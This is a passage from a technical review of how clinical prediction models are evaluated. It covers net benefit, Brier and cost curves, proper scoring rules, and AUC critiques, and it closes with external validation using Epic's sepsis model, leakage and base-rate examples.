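Net benefit varies by chance from one sample of patients to another, but statisticians disagree about whether to report confidence intervals for it. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* recommends intervals for the difference between two strategies at a few key thresholds, and Hoessly also advises showing uncertainty. Van Calster and colleagues give an interval of 0.411 to 0.475 for ADNEX but note that such intervals contradict the principles of decision analysis.

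In a 2023 article, Vickers and his co-authors argue against using statistical significance to choose between options. They imagine a statistician who has to catch a train and can take either of two buses. In the data, one bus arrived in time on 70% of trips and the other on 67%. The difference is far from statistically significant, but the statistician has to take one of the buses and should take the first. Doctors are in a similar position because they can't put off a decision about today's patient until the next study comes out.

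The same article shows that requiring statistical significance would keep doctors from using many models that are probably better than what they do now. In a hypothetical test on 600 men, a prostate model with an AUC of 0.76 avoids 9 biopsies per 100 men at a 10% threshold, but the p-value for its advantage over biopsying everyone is 0.058. The test would need four or five times as many men to have a reasonable chance of a significant result. At a threshold of 7.5% it would need about 12,000, and at 5% even 250,000 would probably not be enough.

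This is a strong argument against requiring significance before using a model, but a weaker one against reporting intervals. The statistician loses nothing by switching buses, while a hospital that changes an established practice has to pay for the change and may find it hard to reverse. Kathleen Kerr and colleagues have argued that policy makers need some measure of uncertainty, especially when the current policy is to treat no one. Vickers and his co-authors agree that uncertainty should guide further research, but they prefer to express it as the probability that the model is the best strategy, or as the expected value of collecting more data.

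If researchers report an interval, it should be for the difference between strategies. A sample that happens to contain fewer cancers lowers the net benefit of both ADNEX and operating on everyone, so it is misleading that the interval for ADNEX's own net benefit includes 0.428, the value for operating on everyone. A rough calculation from the four cells of the ADNEX table gives a 95% interval for the difference of about 3 to 23 needless operations avoided per 100 women. The interval is wide mainly because the result depends heavily on the 20 missed cancers. If ADNEX had missed 33 cancers and avoided the same number of needless operations, it would have been no better than operating on everyone.

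### Cost curves

Computer scientists often use cost curves, which plot the average cost of errors, so lower is better and a perfect model has a cost of 0. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* compares decision curves with one type of cost curve, the Brier curve. (The area under it is the Brier score.) A Brier curve uses the same thresholds as a decision curve, but makes the costs of the two errors add up to 2. A missed event costs 2(1 − t) and a false positive costs 2t. At a 10% threshold these are 1.8 and 0.2, so ADNEX's loss is (20 × 1.8 + 164 × 0.2)/894 = 0.077, compared with 0.103 for operating on everyone and 0.874 for operating on no one. The two measures are related by

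NB(t) = base rate − loss / (2(1 − t)).

Models tested on the same patients at the same threshold have the same base rate and t, so the same model always scores best under both methods.

If two models' curves cross, the model with the better average over several thresholds can be different on a decision curve than on a Brier curve, because the two methods weight outcomes differently. A decision curve gives finding a cancer a value of 1 at every threshold, while the penalty for a needless operation rises from 0.05 at a 5% threshold to 0.67 at 40%. On a Brier curve, the penalty for a missed cancer falls from 1.9 to 1.2 over the same range, and the penalty for a needless operation rises from 0.1 to 0.8.

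Neither set of weights is right for every decision. For prostate biopsy, older men may have higher thresholds because complications are more likely and finding a cancer saves fewer years of life. The harm of an unnecessary biopsy then rises and the harm of a missed cancer falls, as on a Brier curve, but there is no general reason for their total to stay the same, as it does on that curve. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (Chi and Birbil, 2026) proposes training a model to maximise net benefit over several thresholds. The weights given to those thresholds help determine which model the training produces, so they need a justification too.

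The original kind of cost curve also differs by using, for each ratio of costs, whichever cut-off gives the lowest cost on the test data. When a missed cancer is as bad as nine needless operations, the best cut-off for ADNEX is 6%, because its predictions are too low. Using this cut-off reduces the total harm from the equivalent of 344 needless operations to about 317. This is somewhat optimistic, since the cut-off is chosen and tested on the same women. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* suggests adding an equivalent line to decision curves to show how much a model could gain from recalibration alone.

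### What a higher net benefit justifies

Acting on a model's predictions meets the standard set out at the start, better results on average than either default, if the model has a higher net benefit than both defaults. The comparison must use a threshold that reflects the real harms of each kind of error, and patients like those who will face the decision. But doctors may already do better than both defaults without the model. If there are records of what they would have decided, one can calculate the net benefit of their judgment on the same patients and compare it with the model's.

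The conclusion also depends on the action having the effect assumed when the threshold was chosen, which the test data can't confirm. The ADNEX data showed which women had cancer but not how much advanced surgery helped them. If advanced surgery were useless against cancer, operating on no one would be the best policy, but the formula would still give ADNEX a net benefit of 0.443.

A smaller mistake about the effect can also matter. The 10% threshold for the heart drug discussed earlier assumed that the drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth. If it cuts the risk by only a twentieth, the threshold should be 20%, and a high net benefit at 10% doesn't justify treating patients whose risk is between 10% and 20%. Measuring an action's effect requires data on how people fare with and without it, ideally from a randomised trial.

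## Choosing between models when the measures disagree

Two models can both be perfectly calibrated and still change places depending on the measure. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have the event. Model A flags 60 of them, along with 9 patients who don't have it. Model B flags 90 of them, along with 270 who don't. Each model gives everyone it flags one probability and everyone else another, and both probabilities match the true event rates:

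| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 events in 69 patients: 87% | 90 events in 360 patients: 25% |
| Not flagged | 40 events in 931 patients: 4.3% | 10 events in 640 patients: 1.6% |

### The comparison step by step

With two predictions per model, AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity:

- A: (60/100 + 891/900) / 2 = 0.795
- B: (90/100 + 630/900) / 2 = 0.80

To get variance explained, start with the Brier score. In a group where everyone gets the true event rate r, the average squared error is r(1 − r). Weighting each group by its share of the patients gives

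- A: 0.069 × 0.87 × 0.13 + 0.931 × 0.043 × 0.957 = 0.046
- B: 0.36 × 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.64 × 0.016 × 0.984 = 0.077

Predicting the 10% base rate for everyone would give a Brier score of 0.09. Variance explained is therefore 1 − 0.046/0.09 = 49% for A and 1 − 0.077/0.09 = 14% for B. The AUCs are almost equal, but A explains more than three times as much variance as B.

At a decision threshold of 5%, where the odds are 1/19, the net benefits are

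- A: 60/1,000 − 9/1,000 × 1/19 = 0.060
- B: 90/1,000 − 270/1,000 × 1/19 = 0.076
- Acting on everyone: 100/1,000 − 900/1,000 × 1/19 = 0.053

At a threshold of 50%, the odds are 1. Model A has a net benefit of 0.060 − 0.009 = 0.051. Model B's highest prediction is 25%, so nobody reaches the threshold and its net benefit is 0.

B is the better model at thresholds from 1.6% to about 10%, and A is better from there to 87%. B finds 30 more events than A but raises 261 more false alarms, or 8.7 per extra event. That is worthwhile if a missed event is worse than 8.7 needless actions, which means a threshold below 1/(1 + 8.7), or 10.3%. The models are equivalent below 1.6%, where both flag everyone, and above 87%, where neither flags anyone.

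A doctor with a 5% threshold should therefore use B, even though it explains much less of the variance, while one with a 20% threshold should use A, even though its AUC is slightly lower.

### Averages over different costs

Suppose a needless action incurs a loss of c and a missed event a loss of 1 − c, so that the decision threshold is also c. Flores and colleagues show that several common measures average regret over a range of values of c. The measures disagree because they weight those values differently.

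Accuracy at a 50% cut-off puts all the weight on c = 50%, where the two errors are equally bad. A classifies 95.1% of the patients correctly and B classifies 90% correctly, the same as flagging nobody.

The Brier score spreads the weight evenly from 0 to 1. Take a patient with a prediction of s:

1. If the patient has the event, the model misses it whenever c is above s, at a cost of 1 − c. Averaged over all values of c, the cost is the integral of 1 − c from s to 1, which is (1 − s)²/2.
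2. If the patient doesn't have the event, the model triggers a needless action whenever c is below s, at a cost of c. The average cost is the integral of c from 0 to s, which is s²/2.

Both results are half the squared difference between prediction and outcome. The Brier score is therefore twice the average regret. (Flores and colleagues state the result without the factor of 2, although one of their own proofs includes it.)

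B's average regret is 0.039, and 73% of it comes from values of c above 25%, where B flags nobody. Those values make up three quarters of the range, so they dominate the Brier score, but they are irrelevant to a doctor who acts at 5%.

Log loss, the average of −log(probability given to what actually happened), weights each value of c by 1/(c(1 − c)), which favours extreme cost ratios. Thresholds between 1% and 10% get slightly more weight in total than those between 10% and 50%. Predicting the base rate gives a log loss of 0.325. A reduces this by 41%, to 0.192, and B reduces it by 22%, to 0.254, so A is still ahead, but by less than on the Brier score.

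### Hand's critique of AUC

AUC is also an average of regret if the scores are calibrated, but the weights come from the model. Let p be the base rate. Pick a patient at random and use that patient's score, s, as both the cost c and the threshold. The regret is

s × (1 − p) × P(a non-event scores above s) + (1 − s) × p × P(an event scores below s).

Now average this over all patients:

1. Calibration means that a fraction s of the patients with score s have the event. Weighting every patient by s therefore gives the same result as averaging over events alone and multiplying by p.
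2. The first term becomes p(1 − p) times the probability that a random non-event outranks a random event, which is 1 − AUC.
3. Weighting by 1 − s singles out the non-events in the same way, so the second term is also p(1 − p)(1 − AUC).

The total is

average regret = 2p(1 − p)(1 − AUC).

With a base rate of 10%, this gives 0.0369 for A and 0.0360 for B. For A, a threshold of 4.3% gets 93% of the weight and a threshold of 87% gets the rest. For B, a threshold of 1.6% gets 64% and a threshold of 25% gets 36%. The two AUCs are therefore based on different decisions. At A's lower threshold, a missed event is as bad as 22 needless actions, while at B's it is as bad as 63.

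David Hand made this objection in 2009. The harm of missing a cancer depends on the disease and the patient, so it shouldn't change when a hospital tries a different model. Flores and colleagues add that the average score of a calibrated model equals the base rate, and there is no reason for the base rate to match the cost ratio, since rare events are often the most harmful ones to miss.

### Proper measures

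Some measures can be ruled out before anyone discusses costs. A measure is proper if no forecast can improve on its expected value by departing from the true probabilities. The Brier score is proper. If the true probability is p and the forecast is s, the expected score is

p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² = p(1 − p) + (s − p)²,

which is lowest when s = p. The average absolute error is not proper. For a patient with a 30% risk, an honest forecast has an expected error of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, while a forecast of 0% has an expected error of only 0.30.

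Van Calster and colleagues call a measure strictly proper if only the true probabilities achieve the best expected value, as with the Brier score and log loss. They call AUC and net benefit semi-proper, because some wrong probabilities score as well as the true ones. Changing the probabilities doesn't affect AUC if the patients stay in the same order, or net benefit if every patient stays on the same side of the threshold.

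Accuracy is improper at any threshold other than 50%. With a threshold of 10%, a model flags a patient with a 30% risk and will probably be "wrong", so it could raise its expected accuracy by giving this patient a 5% risk instead. Recalibrating ADNEX had the reverse effect. Its probabilities had been too low, and raising them made most of the improper measures worse:

| Measure | Before | After | Proper? |
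|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.133 | 0.118 | Strictly |
| Variance explained | 47% | 53% | Strictly |
| AUC | 0.911 | 0.911 | Semi-proper |
| Net benefit at 10% | 0.443 | 0.444 | Semi-proper |
| Accuracy at 10% | 79% | 69% | No |
| Youden index at 10% | 0.60 | 0.40 | No |
| F1 at 10% (the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity) | 0.82 | 0.76 | No |

Finding 13 more cancers but performing 105 more needless operations adds a net 92 errors, which lowers accuracy by ten percentage points. At a 10% threshold, however, the same trade is a small gain.

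The improvement in the strictly proper measures is weak evidence, since the correction was derived from the same women's data. A simulation by Van Calster and colleagues is more convincing. They generated 2,000 data sets from a model with known probabilities, using a base rate of 30% and a threshold of 10%. The true probabilities had an accuracy of 41%. They then divided every probability below 50% by ten and pushed the others towards 1. This raised accuracy to 74% but cut the net benefit from 0.231 to 0.096, well below the 0.227 from acting on everyone.

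Van Calster and colleagues list expected calibration error (ECE) as strictly proper, but Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) say in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* that it isn't proper at all. The second view is easier to defend. On a finite sample, predicting the base rate for everyone will usually give a lower ECE than predicting the true probabilities, because it puts all the cases in one bin, where chance differences cancel.

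Strictly proper measures also help when one model has the better AUC and another is better calibrated. AUC and ECE have no common scale, but a Brier score can be split into the part that recalibration removes and the part that remains. Recalibration removed 0.015 of ADNEX's Brier score of 0.133, and reducing the remaining 0.118 would require better predictors. Flores and colleagues split log loss in a similar way for two breast-cancer models and found that the one with the lower AUC was better overall because it was much better calibrated.

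However, models A and B both give true event rates, and the proper measures still rank them differently, so properness can't determine which to choose.

### Which measures match any set of decisions

Schneider and colleagues apply a stricter test to measures of how well machine-learning models express uncertainty. Researchers often use these measures without a particular decision in mind. Schneider and colleagues call a measure decision-aligned with a family of decisions, such as whether to treat at different thresholds, if the decisions can be given fixed weights so that the measure always ranks models by their weighted average usefulness.

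For separate yes/no decisions, the Brier score, log loss and accuracy pass, with the weights given above. ECE fails, whatever the weights. To see why, suppose two patients share a bin that runs from 40% to 60%, and one of the two has the event:

- If the other patient's prediction is 45%, raising the first patient's from 45% to 55% moves the average from 45% to 50%. The calibration error falls from 5 points to zero.
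- If the other patient's prediction is 55%, the same change moves the average from 50% to 55%. The error rises from zero to 5 points.

But the consequences of treating the first patient don't depend on the prediction for the second, so no weighting of separate decisions can reproduce a measure that behaves like this. The same argument rules out ranking measures such as AUC, which is consistent with Hand's result that the weights behind AUC change from one model to the next.

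When the decision is to select the k highest-scoring cases, none of the measures examined passes for any k smaller than the total number of cases, because each measure changes with predictions that don't affect which cases are selected.

They call the weights behind the three successful measures "pathological", because accuracy treats both kinds of error as equally harmful, the Brier score treats every ratio between the two harms as equally likely, and log loss gives unlimited weight to cases where one error does almost no harm. This is too harsh on log loss, at least for decisions like cancer surgery, where thresholds of 1% to 10% are common but get only 9% of the Brier score's weight. They propose choosing a family of decisions, giving each decision a plausible weight, and using the average usefulness as the measure.

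In the main experiments, they ranked ten classification models and ten regression models on five data sets each, repeating this on 100 samples of test cases. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Their measures agreed best with the usefulness of the corresponding decisions. Most conventional measures showed little or no agreement when the task was to select the top cases, or to predict only when sufficiently certain. The success of their measures is partly built in, because they tested them on the same kinds of decisions they used to construct them.

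A case study with real payoffs is a fairer test. A wind-farm operator has to offer electricity a day ahead and may pay a penalty if output differs from the offer, so it should bid only when the forecast is certain enough. The median τ between a measure's ranking of the models and the operator's earnings was −0.24 for ECE, −0.16 for log loss and 0.09 for squared error. Both of Schneider and colleagues' measures had the highest median, 0.16, but a τ of 0.16 means that a measure and the earnings order only about 58% of pairs of models the same way. The range across repetitions also included negative values. Schneider and colleagues report more reliable agreement in two studies of lending. The wind-farm result is good evidence against choosing a model by ECE, but it gives little reason to rely on the new measures when the actual payoffs are available.

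### Is the Brier score any use for clinical decisions?

*The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) gives the example of a cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes in 20% of patients. Removing the nodes is fairly harmless, but missing the spread leads to a recurrence. One test has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95%, and another has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 50%. The first test has the better Brier score, even though the second is more useful here because it misses far fewer of the patients whose cancer has spread.

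| Per 1,000 patients | Specific test | Sensitive test |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed | 100 | 10 |
| False positives | 40 | 400 |
| Brier score | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Net benefit at 5% | 0.098 | 0.169 |

The specific test has a much better Brier score, but at a 5% threshold it has a lower net benefit than removing the nodes from everyone, which scores 0.158. The Brier scores in the table treat each test result as a prediction of 0% or 100%. If the prediction is instead the true event rate after each result, the specific test still has the better Brier score, but the gap is smaller (0.117 versus 0.139).

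The Brier score and net benefit can also rank miscalibrated models differently. A model that overestimated risk had a worse Brier score than one that underestimated it (0.171 versus 0.154) but a higher net benefit at a 5% threshold (0.158 versus 0.148).

Their comparison with treating everyone is less fair, because they count that policy as a 100% prediction for each patient, which gives it a Brier score of 0.80. Predicting the 20% base rate for everyone also means treating everyone at a 5% threshold, but its Brier score is 0.16.

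Assel and colleagues use the Brier score themselves in the early stages of building models, but they object to studies that base clinical advice directly on it. One study they cite used Brier scores to choose models for fertility treatment, then recommended those models for deciding drug doses.

Flores and colleagues accept that averaging over implausible thresholds is a mistake, but they would keep the Brier score and restrict the range. To average regret over thresholds from a to b:

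1. Raise any prediction below a to a, and lower any prediction above b to b.
2. Calculate the average squared error.
3. Subtract the squared error of perfect predictions limited in the same way, which are b for every event and a for every non-event.
4. Divide by 2(b − a).

Suppose plausible thresholds for the 1,000 patients run from 5% to 10%. Both models' predictions now become 10% for the patients they flag and 5% for the others. The average squared errors are 0.0870 for A, 0.0862 for B and 0.0833 for perfect predictions. Subtracting the error for perfect predictions from each model's error and dividing by 0.1 gives an average regret of 0.038 for A and 0.030 for B, compared with 0.068 for acting on everyone and 0.093 for acting on nobody. B is now the better model, although its ordinary Brier score is much worse.

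The bounded score also reverses the order of Assel and colleagues' two tests. Flores and colleagues report 0.12 for the sensitive test and 0.18 for the specific one over thresholds from 5% to 20% (in units of twice the average regret). Their rerun of the continuous models is weaker support because its figures don't match the published ones. For instance, the well-calibrated model has a Brier score of 0.17 instead of 0.14.

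In breast-cancer prevention, suggested thresholds for prescribing tamoxifen run from 1.66% to 3%. A model tuned to a 2% threshold had the worst ordinary Brier score of four models, 0.042 compared with 0.026 for the others (lower is better). But it had the best bounded Brier score, which covers only thresholds in the plausible range, at about 18% lower than the rest.

The two sides therefore agree that an ordinary Brier score can't justify using a model in the clinic. The remaining question is whether a range of thresholds needs a single summary number. If there is one agreed threshold, net benefit at that threshold is enough. If one model has the higher net benefit across the whole plausible range, the decision curve shows which to choose. The bounded score is useful when the curves cross, but the model it favors can then depend on the limits of the range. Raising the upper limit from 10%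 to 20% changes the average regret to 0.036 for A and 0.043 for B, so A comes out ahead. A hospital that can run both models cheaply could avoid the problem by using B for patients with thresholds below 10% and A for the others.

### Matching the measure to the decision

Flores and colleagues choose a measure by asking two questions. The first is whether each case is decided independently or the cases compete for a fixed number of places. The second is whether the threshold or number of places is known when the model is selected.

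| | Independent decisions | Fixed number of places |
|---|---|---|
| Known threshold or number | Net benefit; accuracy only if the errors are equally bad | Share of selected cases that are events, or share of events selected |
| Uncertain threshold or number | Brier score or log loss, preferably bounded | AUC or precision-recall area |

Whether A or B finds more events depends on the number of places. With 69 places, A finds 60 events and B finds about 17, because B can't rank the 360 patients it flags. With 360 places, A finds about 73 and B finds 90. They find the same number at about 275 places.

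AUC is a reasonable summary when the number of places is completely unknown. If every number from 1 to 1,000 were equally likely, the model with the higher AUC would find more events on average. But most hospitals know their number of beds more precisely than that.

Proper scores such as the Brier score and log loss suit independent decisions with uncertain thresholds, and Flores and colleagues believe most real decisions are of this kind. However, fewer than 15% of papers in their survey of conference papers used a proper score. Accuracy appeared in 56% of the papers on yes/no classifiers at ICML and 61% at FAccT. At CHIL, a conference on machine learning for health, AUC appeared in 79% and accuracy in 34%.

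A second, stronger language model repeated the original count, and the researchers checked a few papers by hand, so the counts are probably about right. The claim of a mismatch is less certain because it also depends on knowing what decision each paper was concerned with. The stronger model classified the vast majority of these decisions as independent, but the researchers left that result out of their summary because the classification required more complex reasoning.

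## Testing whether the results hold where the system will be used

At a 10% threshold, the ADNEX formula avoided 13 needless operations per 100 women in one group of patients and 30 in another. Every performance statistic depends on both the model and the population, so a hospital needs figures for patients like its own. External validation means testing a finished model on data from a different place, time or population than its makers used. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) stress in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* that testers should apply the model exactly as specified. Refitting it to the new data would mean testing a different model.

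### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies records software to more than half of American hospitals, built a model that regularly gives each patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*, Epic used data on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its documents, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

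In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports an AUC of 0.63. At an alert threshold within the range Epic suggested, the model flagged 18% of patients, with a sensitivity of 33% and a PPV of 12%.

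These alerts were useful only for a narrow range of preferences about how many patients to examine to find one case of sepsis. Sepsis occurred in 12.1% of the flagged stays and 5.4% of the others, so acting on the alerts was better than examining everyone or no one only if the hospital's threshold for examining a patient was a risk between those two figures. A hospital willing to examine more than 18 patients to find one case should have examined everyone, and one willing to examine no more than 8 should have examined no one.

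Epic replied that hospitals need to tune the model before using it, and that Michigan's threshold was low. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the choice of threshold can't explain the gap in AUC, which doesn't depend on any one threshold. Singh gives a more convincing explanation in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, which helps little with the cases they miss.

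### Information from the future

Leakage means training or testing a model with information that won't be available when people rely on its predictions. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured its effect on Epic's sepsis model by changing which of the model's scores they counted. They used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis.

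| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout the stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until clinicians first appeared to suspect sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of suspicion were antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures and a test for lactate. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of them came before the patient met the criteria. In the last row, the PPV is about the same as the base rate, so flagged patients were about as likely to develop sepsis as patients overall.

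One reason for the drop is that the model's inputs included antibiotics, so a high score could simply reflect a doctor's existing suspicion. Lack of data may also account for a good part of the drop, because less is known about a patient early in a stay. A simple comparison model that used no clinicians' orders also fell between the last two rows, from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47.

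Leakage is common well beyond medicine. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), found that it had affected 294 papers in 17 fields. Complex models had seemed much better than logistic regression at predicting civil wars, but most of that advantage disappeared when Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors.

Information about test cases can leak into training even when no case appears in both sets. In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton and colleagues (2020) predicted the mass of trees in central African forests from satellite and environmental data. Their model explained more than half of the variance when they chose test plots at random, but almost none when the test plots were far from the training plots. Neighbouring plots resemble one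 another, so the model's score on the random test came mainly from the similarity between test plots and nearby training plots.

Testers can also introduce hindsight when they choose which scores to count. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied the second version of Epic's model, released in 2022, on 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston. They first used one score per stay, as most studies do. For patients with sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before onset, which nobody could have picked out at the time. For everyone else, it was the highest score of the whole stay. This method gave an AUC of 0.86. When they instead checked every hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the average AUC was 0.62.

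Tuttle and colleagues attribute the gap partly to false alarms that the first method leaves out, and partly to the short stays of patients without sepsis, who have little time to trigger one. The two methods also compare different patients, and those still in hospital after several hours are probably harder to tell apart. A doctor deciding whether to respond to an alert needs the figure from the second method.

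Testers can look for leakage by checking whether each predictor would already be in the records when the prediction is made. They can also repeat the test with an earlier cut-off time, or with whole hospitals or regions kept out of training. A sharp fall in performance suggests that the original figure won't hold where the system will be used.

### A label that stands in for the event

Records rarely contain the event itself, so researchers usually have to infer sepsis from test results and treatments, and their methods differ. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested one set of scores from the second version against three definitions, using 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham health system. The AUC was 0.94 for a definition based on Medicare's quality rules, 0.89 for the research definition Sepsis-3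 and 0.85 for the one used in public-health surveillance. The patients and scores were the same each time, so a difference of this size between two published studies may come from their definitions of sepsis rather than their models.

The label also determines which errors a test can detect. Sepsis-3 requires orders for a culture and antibiotics. If a patient has sepsis that nobody recognises or treats, the patient is labelled as not having sepsis, and a correct alert counts as a false positive.

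The label's onset time can also be wrong. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports that 153 clinicians, surveyed on eight real cases, would have started antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. A model that warns two hours before that onset would then alert five hours after the clinicians would have started treatment. Eight cases is a small sample, and clinicians in a survey about sepsis may suspect it sooner than they would on a busy ward. Still, a hospital should have doctors review a sample of records, including some from patients the label counts as free of sepsis.

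### When only the base rate changes

Suppose a model gives each patient a predicted risk of either 50% or 5.9%, and both predictions are correct at the hospital that built it. The hospital uses a decision threshold of 20%. Events are less common at a second hospital, but patients with events resemble those at the first hospital, as do patients without events. The model flags 80% of events and 20% of non-events at both hospitals.

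| Per 1,000 patients | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 200 | 50 |
| True positives | 160 | 40 |
| False positives | 160 | 190 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| PPV | 50% | 17% |
| Average prediction | 20% | 16% |
| Variance explained | 26% | −45% |
| Net benefit | 0.120 | −0.008 |

At the second hospital, the average prediction is more than three times the base rate, and acting on the flags is slightly worse than not acting on any patient. Neither problem can be detected from the sensitivity or the AUC.

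In this case, the hospital can correct each prediction by multiplying its odds by the new odds of the event divided by the old odds, which is (1/19) / (1/4), or 4/19. The two predictions become 17% and 1.3%. Both are below the threshold, so the hospital would act on no one, and the corrected model would do no harm but provide no benefit at this threshold.

Sensitivity and AUC stay the same only if nothing changes except the proportions of event and non-event patients. The base rate can also fall because fewer patients have high-risk findings, while the risk for each finding stays the same. Suppose a third hospital has only 50 high-risk patients in every 1,000, compared with 320 at the first. About 81 of the 1,000 patients have the event, 25 of them in the high-risk group. The predictions are still calibrated and the PPV remains 50%, but sensitivity falls to 31% and the AUC to 0.64.

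These two cases help to explain why experts disagree about calibration. *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, by Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues, describes calibration as more robust and transportable than measures such as PPV. Riley and colleagues expect some miscalibration whenever a model is moved to a new setting. Calibration carries over to the third hospital but not to the second. Real hospitals usually differ in both ways, so it is safer to expect some miscalibration.

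### A narrower case mix

AUC usually falls when the patients are more alike. In Dutta and colleagues' study, it was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. Two thirds of all encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and only 0.3% of those patients had sepsis. Including them raised the overall AUC because they were easy to distinguish from patients with sepsis. A team planning to use the model for admitted patients should expect an AUC closer to 0.75.

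A lower AUC doesn't always mean a lower PPV. Tuttle and colleagues report an AUC of 0.75 for patients over 69, compared with 0.86 for everyone, but the PPV was about 14% in both cases. Sepsis was twice as common in the older group, which offset the higher false-positive rate. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model's first version did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Sepsis may be harder to distinguish in patients who are already very ill, so the hospitals with the most cases may get the least reliable ranking of patients by risk.

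### Four health systems

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had first tuned the model on its own records. To compare the systems, the researchers found the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases in each.

| Health system | Base rate | AUC | Score needed | False-positive rate | PPV |
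|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 20% |

The new version is clearly better than the old one, which had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 in the same health systems. It also passes a version of the test that the old one failed, since its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test. Dutta and colleagues' results are less reassuring, because leaving out scores from after the first lactate order reduced their AUC from 0.89 to 0.75 under Sepsis-3.

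Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version, which is close to the middle of the independent results but doesn't show how widely they vary. A hospital that copied MetroHealth's alert threshold of 35 might catch far fewer sepsis cases than expected, since Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of them. MetroHealth has the highest AUC, but its PPV is lower than Oregon's because sepsis is less common at MetroHealth.

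The researchers calculated the 60% after excluding patients who developed sepsis before a blood count was available, because the model is unreliable in the first hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of the total.

The AUCs at the four sites differ by up to 0.10, although the 95% confidence interval for each extends only about 0.01 either way. Each interval accounts only for chance variation among that site's patients and leaves out differences between sites. A 95% range for a fifth health system, based on the spread of these four results, is roughly 0.71 to the maximum of 1. Four sites are too few for a precise forecast, but this range is a better guide for a new hospital than the average of 0.87.

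Averages can also combine results from different versions of a product. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a review of 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, in which the sepsis model had a mean AUC of 0.65. Epic pointed out that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models. That is a fair defence of the new version, but more than 100 organisations were still using the old one in August 2025.

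### Running a local test

The first step is to define the target population, meaning which patients will get a prediction, when, and for what decision. Riley and colleagues want the test data to match all three. For example, the research database UK Biobank recruited people aged 40 to 69, so it can't show how a model performs in older patients. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* (Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 70 papers of advice on such tests. In many of them, testing on later patients from the same place counts as a weak test, and testing in a different kind of care, such as a general practice instead of a hospital, counts as the strongest. But a hospital deciding about its own patients needs only a test that is relevant to them, even if harder tests are possible.

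A good way to get relevant data is to run the model silently, as Dutta and colleagues did. The model scores current patients using the records available at the time, but clinicians don't see the scores or any alerts, so the model can't affect treatment or the label.

The test also needs enough events. A precise calibration curve needs 200, which would require about 11,000 encounters at MetroHealth's base rate. Binuya and colleagues also report a looser rule of thumb of 100 events and 100 non-events. Newer methods calculate the sample needed for a chosen level of precision.

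Suppose the second hospital in the base-rate example tests its uncorrected model on 2,000 patients, 100 of whom have the event. If the results match the earlier table, the approximate intervals are:

| Measure | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 72% to 88% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 18% to 22% |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.76 to 0.84 |
| PPV | 17% | 14% to 21% |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 0.31 | 0.26 to 0.38 |
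| Variance explained | −45% | −67% to −23% |
| Net benefit at 20% | −0.008 | −0.017 to 0.002 |

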